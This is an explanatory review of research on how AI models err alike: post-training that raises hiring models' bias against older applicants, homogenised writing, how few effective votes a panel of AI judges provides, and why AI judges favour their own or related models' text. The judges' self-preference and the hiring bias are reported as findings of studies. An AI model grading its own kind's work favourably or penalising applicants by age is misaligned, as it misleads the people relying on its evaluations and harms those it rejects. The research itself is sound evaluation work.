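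After post-training, the callback rate for older applicants fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, with declines in eight of the ten models. The changes for race and gender were less consistent. Callbacks for Black applicants rose by about 1.5 points on average, but the increase nearly disappeared when the researchers left out two unusual models.

The models also agreed much more after post-training. To see why, Bone and colleagues separated two kinds of agreement. They averaged each model's callback rate over the eight variants of an applicant to remove differences due to name and age. The correlation between two models' averages rose by 0.377, compared with only 0.092 for the correlation between their demographic preferences.

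Much of the first increase probably comes from better judgment. Measures of how well applicants' titles, degrees and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in choices for the base models and 16.5% for the post-trained models. Two models that both learn to prefer engineers for engineering jobs will agree more often without sharing any errors.

Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. The share of applicants excluded by this measure rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

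However, every comparison ends with one applicant rejected. If all ten models always recognized the better applicant, they would all reject the same half, and the exclusion rate would be 50% with no errors. If the ten had firm preferences but arrived at them independently, the rate would be about 1%. The measured rise is therefore a rise in consensus. The study has no ground truth for which applicant was better, so it can't establish how much of that consensus is mistaken.

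Some of the base models also barely did the task. Match quality, demographics and occupation together explained less than 3% of the variation in choices by the base version of Moonlight, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A model that always picks whoever is listed first gives everyone a 50% callback rate, so under the study's definition it rejects nobody. So part of the increase in exclusion may come from models starting to base their choices on the applications.

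Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Their profiles were identical apart from names and graduation years, so better matching on skills can't explain the gap. This gap is the part of the models' consensus that most resembles a shared error, if one thinks a graduation date shouldn't decide who gets an interview.

Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training worsened inequality between groups, which is true in percentage points but not as a ratio. The eight groups' exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% after post-training. The gap between the highest and lowest rates therefore grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, while the ratio between them fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

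The level of exclusion also depends heavily on the task. When the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates across the groups rose from 0.4–0.9% to 47–55%. The shift against older applicants appeared again, at 0.075 points. The direction of the age effect seems more reliable than any one exclusion rate.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its Olmo model from several stages of post-training, so the bias can be measured at each of them. The penalty for older applicants was 5.1 points in the base model and 10.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. It stayed near 9 points through the later stages. Supervised fine-tuning also brought the largest improvement in matching applicants to jobs.

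Comparing the models before and after post-training gives good evidence that post-training as a whole changed these decisions, but it doesn't show why ten companies' post-training changed them in mostly the same direction. The companies may have used the same public datasets or pursued similar goals. Or pretraining may have given the models a similar picture of older workers, which affected their decisions only after post-training. Bone and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Itzhak and colleagues that fits this last possibility, since it found that models' biases come mainly from pretraining and secondarily from fine-tuning. Bone and colleagues advise developers to create their own post-training data. Post-training one base model on two unrelated datasets and comparing the results would test whether that helps.

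### Similar writing

Post-training may also make models' writing more alike. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, whose work both Kim and colleagues and Bone and colleagues describe, found that the code a model writes varies less than the code it learned from. It varied even less in models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer.

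In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each. They used a separate program to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of phone cases shared whole phrases.

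Those numbers look less dramatic next to a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, about 0.1, as a guide to the scale. But responses to the same request share a topic even when their ideas differ. For example, two different slogans for the same phone case will both mention phones. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas. Half of those pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8.

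Some excess similarity remained. In the original data, pairs of responses to the same request exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also gave 15 newer models the best-known request from the original study, which asks for a metaphor about time. They disputed the original description of two clusters of answers, but 80.5% of the responses still compared time to a river. Responses to this request were among the least varied in topic. Schaeffer and colleagues note that neither study collected human answers for comparison. At least one study, Wenger and Kenett (2025), did compare models with people on creative tasks, and according to Kim and colleagues, it found that models' responses resemble each other much more than people's do.

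The models' shared preference for describing time as a river is a matter of taste, not an error, because the metaphor is a good one. Its cause is unsettled. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or training on text from other models, but say they can't know because companies keep their training secret. Researchers also disagree about how ingrained the preference is. Wu and colleagues found that changing the prompt did not restore variety, while Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably did. The newer models also described time as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, so at least some of the models had other metaphors available.

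## How much a panel of AI judges is worth

A team that doesn't trust a single AI judge can ask several and take the majority verdict. The argument for this goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters decide independently and each is right more often than not, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. If independent judges are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a majority of three is right on 78%, of nine on 90% and of 25 on 98%.

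The improvement from using a panel depends on the judges making mistakes on different questions, so that right votes can outnumber wrong ones. If all 25 judges erred on the same 30% of questions, the majority would be right on 70%, the same as a single judge.

### Effective votes

Survey researchers face a similar problem, because ten people from one household tell them less than ten strangers would. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 converts n correlated answers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

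n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For a panel, ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges at ρ = 0.44 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two independent judges. Adding more such judges raises that number toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 here.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Each judge gets a score of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and σ² is the variance of one judge's score. If the judges are independent, the share of them that err has variance σ²/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average score would have the same variance as the correlated panel's.

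Panels with the same number of effective votes can differ in how often their majority is right. Suppose two panels each have nine judges who are 70% accurate and whose errors correlate at 0.44. In panel A, all nine judges are wrong on the same 16% of items, and each independently errs on 17% of the rest. In panel B, every judge is right on the easier half of the items, and each independently errs on 61% of the harder half. Both panels have two effective votes, but panel A's majority is right on 83% of items and panel B's on only 63%, which is worse than the 70% a single judge achieves.

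### A panel of nine

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main test used 1,000 items from each of three inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their most common answer served as the ground truth. Kohli also tested the models on RewardBench, in which a judge picks the better of two responses.

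| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On the three inference datasets, the panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what it would have been if the judges' errors were independent. The best single judge beat the panel on every dataset except MNLI, where the panel led by two items in a thousand. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, since Kohli needed the correct answers to know which judge was best. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so voting still gained 4.5 points over picking a judge at random.

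Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on MNLI, and adding the last four raised that by only 0.22. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within the OpenAI and Meta pairs and at 0.39 on average across families, but the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. When Kohli asked the judges to reason before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

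Differences in item difficulty explain only part of the shortfall. To predict how the panel would perform if its judges erred independently, Kohli sorted the items into three levels by how much people disagreed about them, estimated each judge's error pattern at each level, and simulated votes. Differences between the levels explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. With ten levels, they explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset.

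But these levels measure what is hard for people. An item that is easy for people may be hard for every model, and items within one level also differ. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that both kinds of variation make even unrelated judges fail together, so no real panel could be expected to reach the independent ideal. A better test would estimate difficulty from the models' own failures and measure the correlation that remains after accounting for it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) includes this measure in its audit of 18 models.

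Human annotators' errors are also correlated, though less than those of AI judges. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. The method favors the human panel in two ways. Kohli simulated the panels by drawing labels at random from the hundred that people gave each item, which removed the effect of any habits shared by particular annotators. The same annotators also supplied the answers counted as correct.

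The figure of two votes describes only this panel on these tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which measured dependence in a set of small open models and in judges from four leading providers, warns against applying such values to much larger or differently composed panels. It also notes that more accurate judges make fewer errors, which leaves less data for estimating how those errors correlate.

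### When people disagree about the answer

Suppose 45 of the hundred annotators say that two sentences are unrelated, 40 say they contradict each other, and 15 say one implies the other. A judge that answers "contradiction" is wrong under Kohli's rule, although 40 people agree with it. If all nine judges give that answer, they share a reading of an ambiguous sentence, which is closer to shared taste than to a shared mistake.

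Many of the panel's worst failures are cases like this. All nine judges missed the annotators' most common label on 51 MNLI items, of which 36 were in the most disputed third of the data. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen that label. On average, 35% of annotators had given the panel's "wrong" answer.

Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the dependence between judges. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.30 instead of 0.39. The panel had the fewest effective votes on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. But all nine judges tended to favor whichever RewardBench response came first. Kohli randomized the order, so this habit would have produced real shared errors, and a team could remove some of them by showing each pair in both orders.

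Another approach is to compare the split of the judges' votes with the split among people, without assuming one right answer. Kohli measured the share of votes that would have to change for the two splits to match, which was 19% on the least disputed third of the items and 35% on the most disputed third. Nine votes can't exactly match the split among a hundred, and even nine people drawn at random would miss a split of 45, 40 and 15 by around 17%. Even allowing for that, the judges represented disagreement among people poorly.

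### Voting rules that allow for dependence

A majority vote counts every judge equally. The best-known alternative, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates each judge's reliability without an answer key. It infers the likely answers from the votes, uses them to estimate each judge's error rates, then uses those rates to update the answers, repeating both steps until the results settle. The method assumes that, for a given true answer, the judges err independently. If most of them share a mistake, it counts their agreement as strong evidence and lowers the estimated reliability of any judge that disagrees. In Kohli's test, the method scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the plain majority vote.

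Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, replaced the independence assumption with a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighboring atoms influence each other's direction. For yes-or-no votes it has the form

P(votes | true answer) = exp( Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ ) / Z

Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The number hⱼ describes that judge's own leaning. The second sum runs over pairs of judges, and the coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if j and k vote yes together more often than their leanings predict. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The values can depend on whether the true answer is yes or no.

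Nobody knows the true answers in advance, so the method alternates between guessing them and fitting the model:

1. Give each item a provisional probability that its true answer is yes.
2. Predict each judge's vote from the other judges' votes with a logistic regression, once for each possible true answer, weighting the items by their provisional probabilities. This supplies the leanings and couplings without computing Z, which would require a sum over every possible pattern of votes.
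3. Use the fitted model to update each item's probability, and go back to step 2 until the values settle.

If the couplings between judges are the same whether the true answer is yes or no, the pair terms cancel when the method compares the two answers. This leaves a weighted vote whose weights account for redundant judges. If the couplings differ, the combination of votes provides evidence beyond the individual votes.

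An invented example with three judges shows how large the effect can be. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and the judges vote no, yes and yes. When the true answer is yes, judge 2 votes yes 38% of the time and judge 3 votes yes 25% of the time. If they were independent, both would vote yes on about 10% of such items, but they do so on only 0.03%. When the true answer is no, both vote yes on about 1%, so two yes votes from judges 2 and 3 are a sign that the answer is no. A method that uses each judge's exact rates but assumes independence gives yes a probability of 97%, whereas the full model gives it 4%.

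The tests on real data used six judges and three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is good.

| Accuracy | Plain majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

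These are substantial gains for a method that fits its parameters without labels. But Balasubramanian and colleagues chose some settings by hand for best performance, which may have inflated the results, and they did not report how the best single judge scored. In a later test with more judges, separate couplings scored 80.1% on summaries, slightly below the 80.6% for shared ones.

On their conference slide, Balasubramanian and colleagues also gave average couplings within and across model families:

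| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pairs | 0.400 | 0.441 | 0.316 |
| Meta pairs | 0.397 | 0.488 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek pairs | 0.475 | 0.572 | 0.098 |
| Pairs from different families | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.111 |

They concluded that couplings are consistently higher within families than between them. The DeepSeek figure for summaries is an exception, but it rests on one pair because the slide lists only two DeepSeek models. On relevance, the couplings within the Anthropic and Meta families barely exceed the one between families. In the formula above, a coupling of 0.375 means a yes from one judge raises the odds of a yes from the other by about 45%, with the true answer and all other votes held fixed. Like Kohli's correlations, these figures suggest that mixing providers removes only part of the dependence.

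*CARE* (2026) handles scores as well as votes, and addresses a different source of dependence, in which several judges may all give higher marks to long or formal answers. It treats each score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and hidden influences like these. An earlier version, *From Many Voices to One*, first separates broad influences that move many judges' scores together from links between particular judges, then tries to identify which of the broad influences is quality. Across 12 benchmarks, *CARE*'s largest reduction in error was 26.8%.

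The second stage is the difficult one, because the method has no labels. If every judge rewards length as strongly as quality, and longer answers are usually better, the two are hard to tell apart from the scores alone. *CARE*'s mathematical guarantees hold only if the hidden influences meet its assumptions. The method can also include simple programs as judges, such as a word counter, which could help show which influence is length.

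### Can a better rule recover the lost votes?

Kohli argues that no weighting of the judges can turn a panel worth about 2.2 independent votes into one worth three. Among the established rules in that study, the best stable result closed 10.5% of the gap between a majority vote and what independent judges would achieve. Weighting judges by their accuracy, which requires labels, closed less than 1% of the gap on MNLI. Weighting them by their error correlations closed 20.6% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

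That argument goes further than the formula supports, because effective votes describe averages. For example, a panel could split evenly whenever the true answer is no and vote unanimously whenever it is yes, with a coin flip deciding which way. Each vote alone would reveal nothing, and the judges' correlation would put a low ceiling on their effective votes. Yet anyone could tell the answer by checking whether the judges agree. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in a case of this kind, the error rate of the best rule for combining votes falls to zero as judges are added, while a rule that assumes independence never improves on the starting odds. Real judges are unlikely to vote in such a clear pattern, but the example shows that patterns of votes can hold information that an average loses.

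A firmer limit is that a rule that uses only the votes must give the same verdict whenever the votes are the same. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items and wrong on 29 of them. A rule could correct those 29 only by overturning unanimous verdicts, and it would also overturn many of the 290 correct ones unless the errors were mostly under one label. Some clustering is likely, since the judges called too many pairs contradictory, but a new source of evidence would be more reliable.

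The two sets of results are compatible. Kohli did not test the Ising method or *CARE*, and Balasubramanian and colleagues did not estimate how accurate a panel would be if its judges erred independently. Their gain of about seven or eight points over a weighted vote could be a large or small part of the gap between that vote and an independent panel on their tasks. Running both methods on Kohli's votes would show how much of the gap they close there.

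### Judges that confer before voting

Some systems let the judges read one another's answers and reasons, then vote again. This can help if one judge has caught something the others missed and can point it out, but it can also spread a mistake. A judge that reads the same wrong argument from five others may treat the repetition as confirmation, even though all six learned it from similar data.

Kohli's judges voted separately, but their votes show where discussion could have helped or hurt. The majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On 51 of those, no judge had the right answer, so none could have argued for it. On the other 229, a correct minority could have persuaded the others. On another 430 items, the majority was right but at least one judge disagreed, so discussion could have changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

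Discussion would therefore make this panel worse if minorities prevailed equally often whether they were right or wrong. Correct minorities would have to prevail about 1.9 times as often as mistaken ones just to leave the panel's accuracy unchanged. That seems achievable in arithmetic, where a judge can show the faulty step, but harder when the judges disagree about how to read an ambiguous sentence. Discussion may also lower accuracy because it consists largely of reasoning, and Kohli's judges were less accurate when they reasoned before answering.

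Discussion can also make a panel unanimous without changing its verdict, if every judge adopts the majority's view. The unanimous vote then carries no more information than the first round of votes did, so a team that uses debate should keep the first-round votes.

### What panels are good for

A panel can still be the sensible choice when nobody knows which judge is best. Norman, Rivera and Hughes compared 21 judges on three benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one and twentieth on another. On JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, GPT-4o chose the labeled answer on 67% of the items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96%. Because judges can differ this much, a team that has labels for its own task should test single judges first, but a team without labels may prefer a panel's steadier result to the risk of picking a bad judge. In Kohli's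 reading of a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, their panels of smaller models did well against the average judge, which is an easier standard than the best judge.

Panels also protect against faults that affect only some judges. A mixed panel can dilute one judge's self-preference, its tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. Acharya (2026) deliberately corrupted scores and combined the judges' scores with a method designed to resist outliers. With 30% of scores corrupted, three judges with 38 billion parameters in total did better than a single judge with 675 billion. Disagreement among judges is also a useful sign that a person should check the item. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the MNLI items where it was unanimous and on 63% of the others.

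The case for keeping even weak judges is strongest when a team wants a probability and has labeled examples. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) used half of each benchmark to learn how reliable each judge was and to adjust the combined probability to match the observed results. Li then tested the estimates on the other half, once with every judge and once with only the five most accurate. The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better.

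| | Judges available | Loss with the top five | Loss with all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

An ideal predictor can't do worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. A judge that is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once the predictor learns to reverse its votes. A weak judge's dissent may also mark an item as uncertain, but a judge that duplicates the others adds nothing. Li found that the full panel kept its advantage after judges from the same family were removed.

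The losses are surprisingly low. Any item on which the correct answer gets a probability of 50% or less adds at least 0.69 to the total, so an average of 0.006 on RewardBench means the panel got fewer than 1% of pairs wrong. Kohli's panel got 7.3% wrong on the same benchmark, and the best judge in Norman and colleagues' study got 4.4% wrong. Li's panel may have done better because it was much larger and consisted mostly of reward models, which developers train to score answers. The order of the responses may also have revealed the correct answer, since Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench originally always listed the correct response first. Li randomized the order for the judges added to the benchmarks, but checking the existing verdicts for this problem would make the result easier to trust.

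Li's advice also depends on having labeled examples. Without them, a team can't learn which judges to reverse or discount, and a plain majority vote counts a weak judge as much as a strong one. Before calibration, dropping weak judges sometimes improved accuracy.

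## Why AI judges favour text that resembles their own

Suppose an AI judge compares two answers to a question, one from its own model and one from another, and picks its own model's answer. This is self-preference only if the other answer was at least as good. The five main explanations for such choices make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The judge recognizes its own text | The advantage follows the apparent author, so a false label can move it |
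| The judge prefers text it finds predictable | Any predictable text gains, whoever wrote it |
| The judge shares the writer's error | The advantage appears on questions the judge would itself get wrong |
| One model learned from the other's output | A judge favors models trained on its text, even if another company built them |
| The text is better | People and unrelated judges favor it just as much |

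Several of these explanations can apply to the same judge. For instance, training a judge on another model's output probably also makes that model's text easier for the judge to predict. But the explanations call for different remedies. Removing the writers' names helps only if the judge responds to names, and rewriting both texts in one style helps only if it responds to style. Neither corrects a mistake that the judge shares with the writer.

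### Recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and asked either which was better or which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

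The models also tended to prefer their own summaries, and quality can't fully explain this. If two models applied the same standard to the same pairs, each with one summary from each model, and one chose its own 60% of the time, the other would choose its own 40% of the time. The two shares actually added up to more than 100%, so on some pairs each model preferred its own summary.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The models' preference for their own text rose roughly linearly with recognition. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but a model trained to pick its own summary when asked one question may also pick it when asked a similar one.

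In a simpler experiment, researchers labeled the summaries with their authors' names and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the names made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either. The result shows that a label can sway a judge, which is different from the judge recognizing unlabeled text. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove causation or control for the quality of the summaries. Two later studies, by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

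### Predictability

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own text, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

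*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared eight models' verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers defined bias as the difference between these rates, and GPT-4's 52 percentage points was the highest of the eight. Three of the other models rated their own replies too low by this measure.

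That figure could overstate the bias, because people sometimes vote for the worse reply. Suppose a model's reply is better in 900 of 1,000 comparisons and people choose the worse one 10% of the time. They will then cast 180 votes against the model, 90 of them correct and 90 mistaken. A perfect judge would agree with only half of those votes but with 99% of the votes for the model, so its measured bias would be 49 points. The problem applies to GPT-4, which won 88% of its comparisons.

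Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they used six openly available models. Most of the six gave higher ratings to replies with low perplexity, meaning more predictable text, and four did so more strongly than people. Most also treated their own replies and other models' replies about the same when the difference in perplexity was the same. These results fit a preference for predictable text better than a preference for their own text.

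*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examined whether judges favour replies from models in their own family. Models from four families replied to 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared the replies from every pair of families in both orders. No judge scored its own text. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's replies much more support than it gave the others, but Qwen also wrote the best replies. To control for this difference in quality, the researchers compared different judges' support for the same replies.

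| Writer | Support from the judge in its family | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.) The average advantage was 6.7 points. Two people also rated 400 pairs without knowing who wrote them, and agreed on 266. Adding their ratings to a regression did not shrink the family effect, so better writing probably doesn't explain it. However, raters who disagree this often could miss small differences in quality.

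The judge predicted text from its own family much more easily than other text, with a perplexity of about 2 compared with about 4. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their regression, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability caused 61% of the effect, because shared training could make text from the same family both easier to predict and more likely to be favoured for other reasons. They say a better test would vary a reply's predictability while holding its quality fixed.

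The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the replies was swapped. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which can hide a real preference. In the pairs where the winner stayed the same, the family advantage was 21 points, but these pairs may not be typical.

### Training on the judge's output

A teacher model may also grade the students that were trained on its output. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can inflate the grade. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge contests between the students.

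The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same student. If judge A gives its own student 60% of the wins against judge B's student, but judge B gives A's student only 40%, the average is 50% and A's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess across the two students. Because both judges see the same answers, a student can't produce a high score just by writing better.

With a small Mistral model as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. It was about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Those two judges may already have had such similar tastes that neither had a distinctive preference to pass on. The score also fell as the link between judge and teacher weakened:

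| Author of the student's training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

The preference probably doesn't come from judges recognising the text. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain clues. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the preference score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Style and formatting therefore account for much of the preference, though some of it remained after each kind of rewriting.

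The main experiment had no human judges, but in a separate test with human votes, Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge answers from models such as Vicuna, which they class as its students. GPT-4's rate of wrongly favoring a student was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly favoring the other model. Adjusting its scores with a set of held-out examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, while telling it to avoid the bias did not help.

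### Shared errors

A judge can also inflate a score without having any taste in writing. Kim and colleagues showed this by treating one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key and marking other models against them. A marked model gets credit whenever it gives the same answer as the judge, right or wrong. Its scores are therefore

judged accuracy = share where both are right + share where both give the same wrong answer

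true accuracy = share where both are right + share where the model is right and the judge is wrong

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

inflation = share of identical wrong answers − share where the model is right and the judge is wrong

In the earlier example of 100 questions, two models each scored 80%. They gave the same wrong answer to 9% of the questions, and only the first model was right on another 8%. If the second model serves as the judge, it inflates the first model's score by 9 − 8, or one point, to 81%.

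Both terms in the formula come from the questions that the judge gets wrong, and the example has 20 of these. A weak model that gets 4 of them right and repeats the judge's wrong answer on 10 gains 6 points. A strong model that gets 12 right and repeats the judge's answer on 6 loses 6 points, because the judge marks its correct answers as errors. A perfect model would lose 20 points and score 80%, while a perfect copy of the judge would score 100%.

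Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used the most accurate model from each company as the judge. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, and understated that of stronger ones. If errors were independent and wrong answers random, even a weak model's score would usually fall. On a four-option test, a model with accuracy a would lose credit for correct answers on a share a of the judge's mistakes and gain credit for repeating the judge's wrong answer on a share (1 − a)/3. Its score would rise only if a were below 25%, which is worse than guessing. The inflated scores are therefore a sign that the models share mistakes, though errors in the official answer key would also inflate them.

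In practice, judges read answers instead of just comparing them with their own. Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. Nine judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing a key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and to calculate its similarity to each judge with CAPA.

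Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

Models similar to the judge are often accurate, so Goel and colleagues calculated partial correlations between similarity and score that control for accuracy. These ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, and were generally stronger for smaller judges. Similarity therefore accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. This tendency to score models higher the more their answers resemble the judge's, at equal accuracy, is affinity bias.

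Goel and colleagues compared existing models and did not vary similarity by experiment, so the test does not show that similarity caused the higher scores. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also an imperfect guide to the quality of written answers. Similar models repeat more of the judge's mistakes, so shared errors could produce the correlation without any preference for familiar style. If similar models still got higher scores when the analysis included only questions the judge answers correctly, shared errors could not be the whole explanation.

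### When the judge's answer is better

A strong model may choose its own answers because they are usually right. In that case, penalizing self-preference would make the judge worse. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, examined this possibility with math problems, factual questions and programming tasks, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

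Models that were better at the tasks chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. On math problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right 96.6% of the times it chose its own. For the best models on the other tasks, the figure was between 81% and 89%.

A model can score a high percentage on this measure without evaluating the answers. Suppose its own answer is correct on 95 of the 100 problems where its answer and another model's differ in correctness. If it always chose its own answer without reading either one, 95% of its choices would count as justified, and its accuracy as a judge would also be 95%. Chen and colleagues' finding that better problem solvers make better judges could therefore be partly a result of judges choosing their own answers.

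A judge's preference for its own text is easiest to see when its own answer is wrong and the other is right. In these cases, the same Qwen model chose its own answer 86% of the time in math and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models tended to do this at a higher rate than weaker ones, though they gave fewer wrong answers.

Even these cases could occur without the judge preferring its own text. A model that made a mistake while solving a problem may make it again while judging, and would then accept the same wrong answer from anyone. Chen and colleagues can't separate this explanation from self-preference, because every wrong answer in their test came from the judge itself. Tsui's study of planted mistakes suggests that the source can matter, since models caught errors presented as someone else's but missed the same errors in their own output. Repeating Chen and colleagues'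 test with each wrong answer rewritten by another model would show how much of the 86% depends on the judge's own wording.

Having judges reason at length before the verdict reduced these harmful choices, even though reasoning had not helped Kohli's panel.

### A shared taste for machine-written text

Most of these studies compare one model's text with another's, but *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models favor machine-written text over human text. An expanded version, published in the journal PNAS in 2025, used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description written by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a machine-written one, seeing each pair in both orders. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang) studied a similar problem with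 résumés.

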